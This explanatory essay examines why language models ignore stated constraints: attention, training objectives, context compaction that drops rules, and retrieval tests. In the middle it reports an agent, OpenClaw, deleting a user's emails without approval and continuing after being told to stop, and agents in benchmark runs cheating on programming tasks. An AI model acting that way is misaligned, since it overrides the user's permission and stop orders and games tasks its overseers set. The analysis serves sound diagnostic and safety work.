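# Why a language model ignores a constraint it has read, and how to find the cause

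## What it means for a model to have read a constraint

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, each time computing which piece is likely to follow the text so far. People give these models long documents, such as contracts or project plans, and ask for work based on them. Sometimes the result breaks a condition the document plainly states, yet follows minor details from the same pages. A stated condition is a decisive constraint if breaking it makes the whole answer wrong or unusable. Reading a constraint involves several separate steps inside the model, and a failure at any one of them can produce the same bad answer, so a broken constraint does not by itself show that the model never read the page.

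In an invented example, a clinic is moving its patient records to a new software supplier, and a model writes a 30-page plan for the move. Page 17 says that the licence for the old system ends on 30 June and that nobody can read the records after that date. Page 22 specifies the colours of the labels in project documents. The clinic's manager then asks the model for a schedule. The schedule is neat and complete, and every label is the right colour, but it puts the export of the records on 7 July, a week after they become unreadable.

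### Tokens and the context window

Software cuts text into tokens before a model processes it. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* explains that a token can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and that in English it averages about three quarters of a word. In OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, the phrase "tiktoken is great!" comes to six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", "is", "great" and the exclamation mark. The common words take one token each, and the unusual name takes three. The three-quarters figure is an estimate that varies with the language and the model. By that estimate, the clinic's plan of some 15,000 words is about 20,000 tokens long, and the sentence about the licence takes up perhaps 25 of them, or one in 800.

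The context is all the text a model can use when it produces its next token. In the clinic case it should hold the plan, the manager's request, any standing instructions from whoever runs the software, and as much of the schedule as the model has already written. The context window is the maximum size of the context. *Context windows*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares the window to a working memory and contrasts it with the large body of text used to train a model. The clinic's model may have learned a good deal about record systems in training, but it can get the date this licence ends only from the context.

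OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for the company's most capable model, lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input may take up 922,000. The clinic's plan would fill about 2% of that window, so lack of room is a poor explanation for the wrong date. The plan may still have been removed, however, because the software around a model can replace older parts of a session with a summary (compaction). Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall fall as the context grows.

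If the sentence on page 17 was in the context word for word, that only made it available to the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how software turns a conversation into one flat sequence of tokens, in which special markers show where each message begins and ends and whether it belongs to the system (standing instructions), the user or the assistant (the model itself). These markers label whole messages, and none of them singles out a sentence inside a message as binding. Pages 17 and 22 sit between the same two markers, so the licence date has the same formal status as the label colours. Writing "IMPORTANT" in capitals above the licence clause adds a few more tokens to the sequence, which may change the output but do not oblige the model to do anything.

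### How one attention head weighs earlier text

If no label separates binding text from trivial text, the model has to separate them as it computes. Most current language models descend from the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Components called attention heads add information from earlier tokens to the current token's vector. Suppose the model has just written "Export of records:" and is about to produce a date. One head then works as follows.

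1. **Query.** The head multiplies the vector of the current token by a matrix of learned numbers. The resulting shorter vector, the query, represents roughly what kind of earlier token is relevant at this point.
2. **Key.** A second matrix turns the vector of each token so far into a key, which represents what that token offers for a match. A third matrix produces a value for each token, the information it will pass on if it matches.
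3. **Score.** The head takes the dot product of the query with each key: it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The better the match, the higher the score. It then divides each score by the square root of $d_k$, the length of the key, which keeps long vectors from producing extreme scores.
4. **Softmax.** The head raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. This gives every token an attention weight between 0 and 1, and all the weights add up to 1.
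5. **Weighted sum.** The head multiplies each value by its weight and adds the products together. This sum is what it passes on.

In matrix form, with the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as *Q*, *K* and *V*, the five steps are one line:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Suppose three tokens have dot products of 16, 8 and 0. With $d_k = 64$, as in the original design, their scores are 2, 1 and 0, and the softmax gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a fourth token also scores 2, the first token's weight drops to 0.40, although its score hasn't changed. The weights are shares of a fixed total, so each added token reduces the weight of the others. A head can still single out one token in a long text, because the exponential rises so steeply that a token with a score of about 9.9 takes half the weight against 19,999 tokens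 that all score 0. But the score measures how well a query matches a key, and the formula has no term for what happens to the clinic if the model misses the token.

The order of the text also matters. A token's vector can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, because the model sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero. The vectors for page 17 can therefore reflect pages 1 to 17 but not a request that comes after the plan, so they cannot encode that the licence date limits the schedule requested there. The model has to make that connection later, while it processes the request or writes the answer. Reasoning models have another chance to make it, because they produce tokens that the user does not see before they begin the visible answer. If the licence date appears among those tokens, it enters the context a second time, next to the task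 it affects.

### From many heads to the next token

One head is a very small part of a model. The original transformer had six layers with eight heads each, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers. Between one set of heads and the next, a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes heads as moving information from one token to another, and each layer as adding its result to a running total, called the residual stream, that all later layers can use. What a layer adds stays there unless another layer cancels it. The paper bases this description on toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward networks, and says that a full account of large models is a long way off. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's vector into a probability for every token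 that could come next.

For the licence date to change the schedule, several steps must succeed, which I describe here in a simplified form because real models are messier. Some attention heads must first link "30 June" to "licence" and "ends" within page 17. When the model reaches the export line, thousands of tokens later, other heads must bring that information forward. Later layers must combine it with the fact that an export has to read the records. The result must then make a June date more probable than 7 July, even though much else in the context may favour 7 July, such as a preparation phase that runs to the end of June. Any of these steps can fail even when the sentence is intact in the context.

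This is also why a high attention weight does not prove that a passage affected the response. The weight belongs to one head in one layer. The value vector it multiplies may carry little information, and later layers may cancel the head's output.

### Salience and importance

A passage's salience is how strongly it influences the model's output compared with the rest of the context. Its importance is how much the right answer depends on it. Salience depends on the model, and one can measure it from outside with a removal test, which runs the same task with and without the passage. Importance depends on the clinic, so it would be the same if a person or a different model drew up the schedule.

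In the clinic case, salience and importance don't match. Suppose the manager deletes the colour rule from page 22 and the labels in the next schedule change. She then restores the rule and deletes the licence sentence instead, and the export stays on 7 July. The colour rule has high salience but hardly any importance, because a wrongly coloured label wastes only ten minutes of someone's time. The licence sentence has no measurable salience for the export date, even though the patient records depend on it.

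The trivial rule may have prevailed over the licence condition because its key matched the model's query more closely, though only a test could confirm this. Page 22 states what a label looks like, which is almost exactly what the model needs when it writes one. Page 17 describes a licence and doesn't mention the export. To use it, the model has to infer that the export must finish by 30 June, because an export has to read the records and nobody can read them from 1 July. Details of format often have this advantage because they describe the output itself, whereas a condition describes the world and the reader has to work out what it rules out.

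### What training rewards

Training doesn't necessarily close the gap. A schedule that loses the records is plainly bad, but the usual training signals don't measure how bad it is.

In the first stage developers train a model to predict the next token of existing text. For a text of *T* tokens the quantity they minimise is the average

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

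where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token adds a lot to this sum if it was surprising, and its consequences in the world add nothing. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) makes a related point about perplexity, a common score derived from this average: it "treats all tokens equally regardless of position". In a schedule of 400 tokens the day and month of the export might be two, so half a percent of the terms decide whether the clinic keeps its records. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, say outright that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The next stage, instruction tuning, replaces web pages with examples of good answers but, as Lambert explains, keeps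 the same per-token formula.

Then comes training on preferences, which does judge the answer as a whole. In the version that Ouyang and colleagues used, people compared several answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. It gives each answer a single number, and further training pushes the language model towards answers with higher numbers. The standard form, which Lambert sets out, makes the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their rewards, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

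$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The rater supplies only a choice, so choosing between a schedule that saves the records and one that loses them is recorded in the same form as choosing between a friendly email and a slightly friendlier one. If both schedules miss the deadline, the comparison contains no information about the deadline, and the schedule with the right colours may well win. A rater can also penalise the wrong date only after noticing it, which here means reading 15,000 words or happening to see page 17. Raters who do notice will mark the bad schedule down, so this training puts some pressure on a model to respect stated conditions, though the pressure is weakest for the conditions that are easiest to overlook.

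This argument does not fully cover a newer method, training with rubrics, which Lambert describes as lists of weighted criteria for a particular request. One template reserves its top category for facts and safety checks whose "omission invalidates the response". A rubric for the clinic's schedule could contain the line "export finishes by 30 June", and training would then penalize a response that overlooked page 17. But someone, in practice often another model, has to find the constraint before writing that line. A model trained this way may well get better at checking for such conditions in general, but it still receives the manager's request without a rubric.

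### Five possible causes

The wrong date on the schedule could therefore come from different faults, which need different repairs. It makes sense to test for them in a fixed order, because a later test means little until the earlier ones have passed. For example, moving a sentence to a better position can't help if it was never in the context. There can be more than one cause. A single run is also weak evidence, because a model usually draws each token at random according to its probability, so the same request can produce 7 July on one run and 24 June on the next. The last three tests compare the compliance rate, which is the share of runs in which the export finishes by 30 June.

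| Cause | Test | Telltale result |
|---|---|---|
| The text was no longer in the context | Search the exact input the model received for the licence sentence | The sentence is missing, or a summary without the date has replaced it |
| The model could not find it | With the plan in the context, ask when the old system's licence ends | A wrong date or none, although the sentence is there |
| Position or length weakened it | Move the sentence to the start or end of the plan, or cut unrelated pages, and ask for the schedule again | The compliance rate rises, although the sentence has not changed |
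| The model could repeat it but did not act on it | Ask for the licence condition and, in separate runs, for the schedule | The model restates the condition correctly, and the export still falls on 7 July |
| Something else outweighed it | Remove competing passages or instructions one at a time | The compliance rate rises when one particular passage is gone |

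## Check that the constraint was still in the context

The model may not have received the clinic manager's whole plan, even though she can see it in the chat window just above her request for a schedule. For each answer, the software assembles a separate text to send to the model, which may contain all of the plan, part of it, or only a few lines about it. If the licence sentence was missing from that text, rewording it in the plan would not help. A quick way to check is to search the text that the model received for the sentence.

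### Getting the exact text

A program that uses a model sends it the entire context in each request, including the results of any tools, which are functions the model can call to open a file or run a search. An agent is a model that software runs in a loop so that it can work through many steps. It may send hundreds of requests in one session, and the context can differ each time. The request to inspect is the one that produced the wrong date, because the software may have removed the sentence after the first request.

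Developers can have their software save every request before sending it. People who use a finished chat product often can't see the requests. The closest they can get is to start a new session and paste the licence sentence next to the question. If the date is then correct, the sentence was either missing before or had too little influence on the answer, and this test doesn't distinguish between the two. Asking the model whether it can see page 17 is less useful, because a model can say yes without having the page.

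Even a saved request may not show what the model read, because some providers edit the context on their own servers after the request arrives. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's developer API can summarise a conversation or clear old tool results this way. Anyone who finds the constraint in the log should therefore check whether the request also turned on one of these features.

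A search for "30 June" can find the date even when the condition attached to it has been lost. For example, "Old system: licence to 30 June" contains the date but leaves out that the records will become unreadable. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) compared an automatic keyword search with the judgement of two human readers. The readers found that 28% of the rules the search had counted as preserved were weakened, mostly because a qualifier was missing. So someone has to read the passage around each match and also search for other wordings, such as "end of June".

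### Cut, not found, half read or cleared

The simplest way to lose a passage is truncation, in which software cuts the context to a fixed size, usually by dropping the oldest messages. The log then begins in the middle of the session, or a document stops partway through a sentence. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave agents a rule early in a session and later asked for something that would break it. When the software kept only the most recent messages, the agents broke the rule in 38% of runs. When it also kept the oldest message, which held the rule, they never broke it. In another test, using Microsoft's agent-building framework AutoGen, a component that keeps only recent messages removed the rule in all 20 runs, and the model broke it each time.

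A search step can leave a passage out of the context even though it is still in the stored document. Many systems divide documents into short passages and send the model only those that rank highest for the current request. The manager asks for a schedule for the move, and page 17 may well rank below other pages because it is about a licence. The log will then contain several passages from the plan but not the one from page 17.

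Zerhoudi and colleagues measured how often a search misses rules that apply to a query. They mixed 33 passages from a shop's customer-service policy with 1,000 scientific documents and ran 50 queries, each with about 12 applicable rules. A standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query found 43% of the applicable rules in its first 20 results. Ranking by similarity of meaning found 67%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, choosing from a list of 100 candidates, found 61%. Scientific documents should be easy to tell apart from a shop's policy, so a search among hundreds of similar business documents may do worse.

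A constraint can also be missing from the context because the model read only part of the source. Tools that open files or mailboxes often return one portion at a time, and the model has to request each one separately. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the email tool returned at most 25 messages per call from an inbox of 460. In early trials the agent sometimes treated the listing as complete before it had reached every message, and the experimenters had to add a reminder of how many were left. Comparing the portions in the log with the length of the file shows whether the model read all of it. In the clinic case, the label colours come from page 22, so the model is unlikely to have simply stopped reading before page 17.

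Software can also remove a document from the context after the model has read it. Salle and colleagues describe a common method that keeps the latest exchange and about 40,000 tokens of recent tool results. It replaces older results with a short note that their content is gone, provided this frees at least 20,000 tokens. If an agent had opened the clinic's plan as a file, the software could remove the plan's 20,000 tokens once enough newer results had followed. The log would still show the file's name and that the agent had opened it, so a hasty reader might conclude that the plan was still in the context.

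### How compaction works

Compaction is harder to spot because the summary it produces reads well and usually mentions the right topics. The usual process has five steps.

1. **Counting.** After each turn, the software compares the length of the context with a threshold. Salle and colleagues put the usual threshold at 90 to 95% of the context window, though Chen cites practitioners who compact at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens to save money and time.
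2. **Asking for a summary.** The software adds an instruction to summarise the work so far. Anthropic's default instruction, which Wang and colleagues reproduce, asks for anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." Another, called the Pi prompt, has a separate heading for constraints and preferences.
3. **Writing.** A model, usually the one doing the task but sometimes a cheaper one, writes the summary token by token. A constraint gets into the summary only if it is salient enough at this moment, before the request that will depend on it has necessarily been made.
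4. **Replacement.** The software starts a new context with the standing instructions, the summary and a message telling the model to continue. Later requests no longer contain the original messages, even if the user can still scroll up to them.
5. **Repetition.** When the new context fills up, the process starts again, and the old summary is now part of the text to shorten.

In the main experiments by Wang and colleagues, summaries of 100,000-token contexts were only about 350 to 860 tokens long, and summaries of contexts a tenth as long were nearly the same size. The clinic's licence sentence, at 25 tokens, would fill between 3 and 7% of such a summary. The summary would also have to cover the current state of the work, the decisions so far and the next steps, which would leave less room for the licence sentence.

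*CliffCompaction* (2026) explains that each round of compression is lossier than the last because it starts from text that is already incomplete. If the first summary omits the licence date, the second can't restore it unless the manager repeats the date or the agent opens the plan again.

### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, let an agent called OpenClaw work on her email. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), she said she had told it to confirm before acting, but ended up "watching it speedrun deleting your inbox". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* includes a later post with more detail. She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. On her real one, the agent acted without her approval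 and kept going after she ordered it to stop.

Accounts of the damage differ. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, says hundreds of emails were lost. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent tried to delete them.

Yue observed the instruction, the unapproved action and the failed commands, but she inferred the cause. She wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction". This fits the order of events, but only the compaction summary and the request before the first deletion could confirm it. Another user suggested that instructions to be proactive, stored in the agent's settings files, had played a part. Yue replied that she had deleted all those she could find but might have missed something, and that she hadn't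 worked this part out. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop, since those commands came later.

Wang and colleagues then recreated the situation to test whether compaction could have this effect. They gave a similar instruction to an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and compacted its context with the Pi prompt, which OpenClaw uses. They produced 20 summaries and continued from each one five times, with neutral messages such as "Keep going." The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them afterwards.

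The instruction survived in only five of the 20 summaries. Deletions occurred in 2 of the 25 sessions that started from those five summaries, and in 28 of the 75 that started from the other 15. These rates are rough, because 100 sessions from 20 summaries are not 100 independent trials. Still, the experiment makes Yue's explanation plausible, though it can't establish what happened in her inbox. When the experimenters repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, 13 of the 100 sessions still ended in a deletion, so having the instruction in the context helped a great deal but didn't always prevent deletions.

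### What changes when only the rule is missing

An incident like Yue's has many possible causes at once. Chen tried to isolate one of them with nine artificial tasks. Each session includes a rule, for example that no email may go to an address outside the company. A long stretch of unrelated work follows, and then a request that would break the rule, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. The model answers with a single tool call, and a program checks whether that call does the forbidden thing, so no one has to interpret the answer. The measure is the increase in violations due to compaction:

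$$\Delta = v(M,[C(H);r]) - v(M,[H;r])$$

Here *H* is the session so far, including the rule; *C(H)* is the compacted version of *H*; *r* is the forbidden request; and *v* is the probability that model *M* breaks the rule.

Seven models from seven developers went through 1,323 runs, 189 under each of seven conditions. With the rule in the context, no model broke it in any run. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs. As a baseline, models that were never given the rule did what it forbids in 47% of runs.

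The 30% is an average over very different models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 broke the rule in 59% of runs after compaction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19%, Gemini-3.5-flash in 4% and GLM-5.1 in none. DeepSeek's rate was higher than the 37% it had without any rule. Chen concludes that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, but the difference is 16 of 27 runs against 10 of 27, which chance could produce.

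Violations depended on whether the rule survived the summary. The models broke the rule in none of the 90 runs where a judge, itself a language model, found it in the shortened context, and in 38% of the 315 runs where the judge did not. These counts include runs in which Chen deliberately interfered with the summary, but a check of 81 runs with ordinary compaction gave almost the same result, with violations in none of the 18 runs that kept the rule and 40% of the 63 that lost it.

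This is still a correlation, since a summary that omits the rule might be bad in other ways too. To rule that out, Chen took a summary that lacked the rule and added only that. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs with the original summary and in none with the rule restored. It also never broke the rule in an uncompacted session of 5,900 tokens. Restoring one sentence is the right test of cause, but Chen tested only one model. The uncompacted session was also short, so a visible rule might still weaken over much longer ones.

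GLM-5.1's perfect record with its own summaries might mean that it follows constraints unusually well. In another experiment, one model wrote the summary and a second model acted on it, with five tasks and 15 runs for each pair.

| Summary written by | Violations when DeepSeek acts | When GLM acts | When Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

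GLM did well mainly because it wrote summaries that kept the rule. It broke the rule in about half the runs when it was given a summary by DeepSeek. The agent matters too. With the same DeepSeek summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule almost three times as often as Claude, so Chen goes a little too far in concluding that the summariser and not the agent drives the failure. Still, anyone who changes the model that writes the summaries should test again, even if the agent stays the same.

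The kind of rule mattered even more. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points on average for rules that only a particular organisation would have, such as a spending limit of $100 or a ban on emails in other languages. It raised them by 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Training has already taught models to refuse many requests that break these norms, so they can follow them without a reminder. A model has no such training for the clinic's licence date. A system can therefore pass a standard safety test after compaction even if it has lost every rule specific to its user.

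As Chen tightened the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%. The rule's source also mattered. Violations did not increase when the rule was in the system message, which many frameworks leave out of compaction. After compaction, they rose by 50 points when the same rule was in a user's message, 45 points when it was in a stored memory, and 33 points when it was in a tool result. Uploaded plans and opened files normally arrive by one of these three less protected routes.

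### How much survives a summary

Estimates of how many constraints survive range from almost none to almost all, and they don't measure quite the same thing.

| Study | Constraints | Still present after one compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 15 user instructions, inserted at the start of long sessions | 17% on average, from 0% to 98% |
| Wang and colleagues | 126 constraints that people had written in reports of software problems | 28.6% with the best method |
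| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Safety rules in 20 sets of instructions for agents, cut to half their length | 53% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Salle and colleagues | Three rules against cheating in a programming task | About 69% |
| Salle and colleagues | 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions | 81% |

The 17% needs caution because it is a plain average of 24 combinations of method and session type, and two of the methods don't have a language model write a summary. One keeps the last five turns and the other deletes individual words, and both kept almost none of the constraints. Without these two methods, the average is about 23%. The range is more informative than the average. With the Pi prompt, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the constraints in long research sessions but 6.7% in chats that the experimenters had stitched together from many separate conversations. A summariser that does well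 on one focused task may do badly in a chat that covers many topics.

Summaries kept more constraints under some conditions. When gpt-oss-120b summarised agent sessions with the Pi prompt, it kept 36% of constraints from the start of the session, 57% from the middle and 80% from the end. Retention reached about 90% when sessions were 10,000 tokens long instead of 100,000. Introducing a constraint with the words "This is an important constraint:" raised retention from 24% to 38% in one comparison, so most of the constraints still disappeared. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's summary prompt asking for every lasting constraint, retention in the stitched chats rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% for another.

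The share of safety rules that survived in Zerhoudi and colleagues' experiment fell from 53% to 10% after five rounds, although the prompt told the model to keep every rule word for word. They call this drop the compaction cliff. Their exact figures are uncertain, partly because they cut each output to the permitted length before scoring it, so any rule written past the cut counted as lost. Their limitations section also reports 19 to 42% for one round across four families of models, while their results report 45 to 53%. The decline over several rounds is easier to trust because other experiments found it too. In Chen's tasks, violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds. In Salle and colleagues' programming task, summaries lacked about one of the three rules after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

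What a missing constraint does to behaviour depends on what the model would have done without it. A model that prefers metric units anyway will seem to obey a lost instruction to use them. Wang and colleagues correct for this with a measure they call effective retention:

$$ER=\frac{c_{\text{comp}}-c_{\text{none}}}{c_{\text{best}}-c_{\text{none}}}$$

The three terms are compliance rates: after compaction ($c_{\text{comp}}$), in a session that never contained the constraint ($c_{\text{none}}$), and with the constraint added after the summary ($c_{\text{best}}$). An *ER* of 1 means that compaction did not reduce compliance, and 0 means that it had the same effect as never stating the constraint. In one test where the model could write freely and call tools, the rates were 31.8%, 27.8% and 99.7% respectively, which gives an effective retention of about 5.5%. The model followed the constraint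 nearly every time when it was added after the summary, but after compaction alone it behaved almost as if the user had never stated it.

### Why task scores can stay the same

Although compaction loses this much, it often doesn't make agents' work worse. Salle and colleagues ran agents on long tasks, such as reproducing research papers and rebuilding programs from scratch, and compacted the context at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, earlier and more frequent compaction made no measurable difference to the scores. But GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 0.38 on the research papers with the earliest compaction and about 0.60 with later compaction. The experiment covered only a few tasks, with two runs for each setting, so it could have missed small effects.

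Compaction can even improve an agent's performance. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, found that compaction raised GPT-5.4's score on one set of tasks by 6.4 points, although agents with compaction made 1.7 to 3.1 times as many model calls.

In the same programming runs with stable scores, the summaries also omitted rules against cheating. There were three: not copying the original program, not using the internet and not building on the original. On average, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 of the three rules from each summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. The summary prompt had an explicit instruction to include constraints that should persist.

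Both results can be true because the agent can recover details of its work that a summary omits, but not the rules. Its code, notes and results are in files, so it can open a half-finished program to see what it does. The rules were only in the first message, so once a summary omits them, no file contains them. The score also mainly measures the finished work, so an agent that has forgotten not to use the internet can still score well if its program passes the tests.

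The same pattern appeared in the 44 real coding sessions that Salle and colleagues examined. Summaries left out 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. A likely reason, though the experiments didn't test it, is that a model writing a summary includes what is needed to continue the task, and the task can continue without a prohibition.

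These results don't show that lost rules caused the cheating. In the programming runs, agents began to cheat before the first compaction, while the rules were still in the context. An agent that is already breaking a rule may also be less likely to include it in its summary, so the violation could cause the loss. The best evidence that a missing rule leads to violations comes from the experiments that removed and restored it, but those used much simpler tasks.

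The clinic's problem falls between the two kinds. The licence date is in a file, so an agent could recover it by opening the plan again. But the summary reads smoothly and doesn't show that the date is missing, so the agent has no reason to look. If someone scored the schedule for completeness, order and label colours, compaction would appear harmless.

### Storing constraints outside the summary

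If the constraint disappears in the summary, the software can store it separately, which Chen calls pinning. The software copies each rule into a store that compaction never touches. After every compaction, it inserts the exact wording into the new context and checks that it is there. With pinned rules, violations fell to 0% for all seven models, and pinning added about 47 tokens per compaction. It also didn't make the models refuse harmless requests. They completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in an ordinary uncompacted context. Chen describes a similar design, SafeContext, which Santos-Grueiro developed independently in 2026 to pin the information that controls an agent's behaviour.

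Pinning constraints requires identifying them first. Wang and colleagues used a small language model to read each user message as it arrived and add any lasting instruction to a list. The software then attached the list after the summary. The lists contained 90 to 95% of the test constraints, and compliance on questions with two possible answers rose from about 54% to between 93 and 96%. The list stood immediately before the question, which is a favourable position.

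A document like the clinic's plan is a harder case. The small model reads only what the user writes, so it would miss a plan that an agent opens as a file. It is also instructed to skip background facts that don't imply a rule for its behaviour, and a sentence about when a licence ends looks very much like a background fact.

Zerhoudi and colleagues tested this weakness by writing 50 safety rules in four grammatical forms and asking models to pick them out. GPT-5.4-mini recognised every rule written as a command, but only 62% of those written as plain statements, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". A search for words like "never" and "must not" found none of the plain statements. Such statements are common where mistakes are dangerous, and made up about half of 564 safety sentences from American drug labels.

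Recognition improved to 90% when the model judged whether some action would become unsafe without the sentence, instead of judging the sentence's wording. That question suits the licence sentence, because an export on 7 July looks harmless without it. The method then pins every sentence that it recognises and compresses the rest. In a test with 200 medical scenarios, 95.5% of the safety facts survived, compared with 81% in ordinary summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model had failed to recognise nine of the lost facts as constraints, so the method didn't pin them.

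If her software doesn't compact the standing instructions, the clinic's manager can add "The export must finish by 30 June, because nobody can read the records after that date" to them by hand, then confirm that the sentence is in the next saved request. That works for a constraint she already knows about. For a constraint in a plan that nobody has read closely, the original document has to stay available, and the agent needs an instruction to reopen it before committing to a date.

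## Test whether the model can find the constraint

If the model received the licence sentence, the next step is to check whether it can find it. The simplest test is to ask "When does the licence for the old system end?" A wrong answer would mean that the model can't find the sentence even when the question describes it. A right answer wouldn't show that the model could find it while writing the schedule, because the manager's request didn't mention a licence and the model had to identify the licence as relevant without that cue. Researchers have built harder tests that are closer to that situation, and their results suggest which questions to ask about the plan.

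### How a retrieval test works

A retrieval test plants a fact (the needle) in a long text (the haystack) and asks the model to report the fact. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used needles such as a sentence saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. Its test had five parts, which most later tests share.

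1. **Needle.** The tester chooses a fact that the model can't know or guess. Wu and colleagues inspected the models' answers by hand to make sure that none came from training.
2. **Haystack.** The tester cuts an unrelated text to a fixed length. Wu and colleagues used 20 lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens.
3. **Depth.** The needle goes in at a chosen point between the start and the end of the haystack. There were ten such points for each length.
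4. **Question.** The model receives the whole text and a question that only the needle answers, here what the best thing to do in San Francisco is.
5. **Scoring.** A program compares the answer with the needle, or a second model judges whether the two agree.

Three needles, 20 lengths and 10 depths gave about 600 tests per model. Testers usually show the results as a grid of coloured squares, one for each combination of length and depth.

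A perfect grid shows that the model can copy a sentence from anywhere in a text of that length when the question describes the sentence. For the clinic, this would make it unlikely that the model simply can't retrieve text from page 17. But *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) points out that a needle is easier to retrieve when it is unrelated to its surroundings. A sandwich stands out in a text about something else, whereas the licence date is one of many dates in a software plan. The question also reveals that there is something to find and usually repeats some of the needle's words.

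### The attention heads that copy

Wu and colleagues wanted to know which parts of a model do the finding. They looked for attention heads that copy, which they call retrieval heads. A head copies a token if, when the model produces that token, the head gives its highest attention weight to the same token inside the needle. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle that it copies:

$$\text{retrieval score}(h)=\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|}$$

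Here *k* is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head *h* copies. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. In every model tested, only about 3 to 6% of the heads had an average score above 0.1, and roughly half or more scored zero.

To test whether these heads find the needle, Wu and colleagues switched them off. Disabling the top 50, about 5% of all heads, lowered every model's score on the needle test to below 50%. Disabling the same number of other heads at random lowered scores much less. Without their retrieval heads, the models still wrote fluently but invented answers, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge. With only some of the heads disabled, a model might mention the sandwich but omit Dolores Park. The clinic's manager should therefore check that an answer contains the whole condition and not just the date.

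Some answers were wrong even with all heads working. When a model reported the wrong part of the haystack, its retrieval heads were active but focused on the wrong place. When it gave an answer that wasn't in the text, they mostly attended to the first token, which carries little information. As a rough guide, if the clinic's model gives a wrong date that appears elsewhere in the plan, it probably retrieved from the wrong place. If the date appears nowhere in the plan, the model probably didn't retrieve anything.

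The retrieval heads a model uses change from token to token, so a fixed list of them is too simple. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, used about 13 copying heads per token on average, but 238 of its 1,024 heads copied something at least once. Disabling whichever heads were copying at each moment hurt retrieval more than disabling the same number from a fixed list. Part of that result follows from the experiment's design, because the researchers disabled exactly the heads that had just found the right token.

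Both definitions count only exact copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) notes that these definitions can miss heads that retrieve by meaning, for example when a model paraphrases a passage or reasons about it. The clinic's schedule needs retrieval by meaning, because a correct schedule might put the export on 24 June and never contain the words "30 June". A model could therefore copy the licence date well and still fail to use it.

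### Questions that share no words with the needle

Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NoLiMa*, built a test in which the question and the needle share almost no words. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. Searching for "Dresden" finds nothing, so the model has to connect the two by knowing that the opera house is in Dresden.

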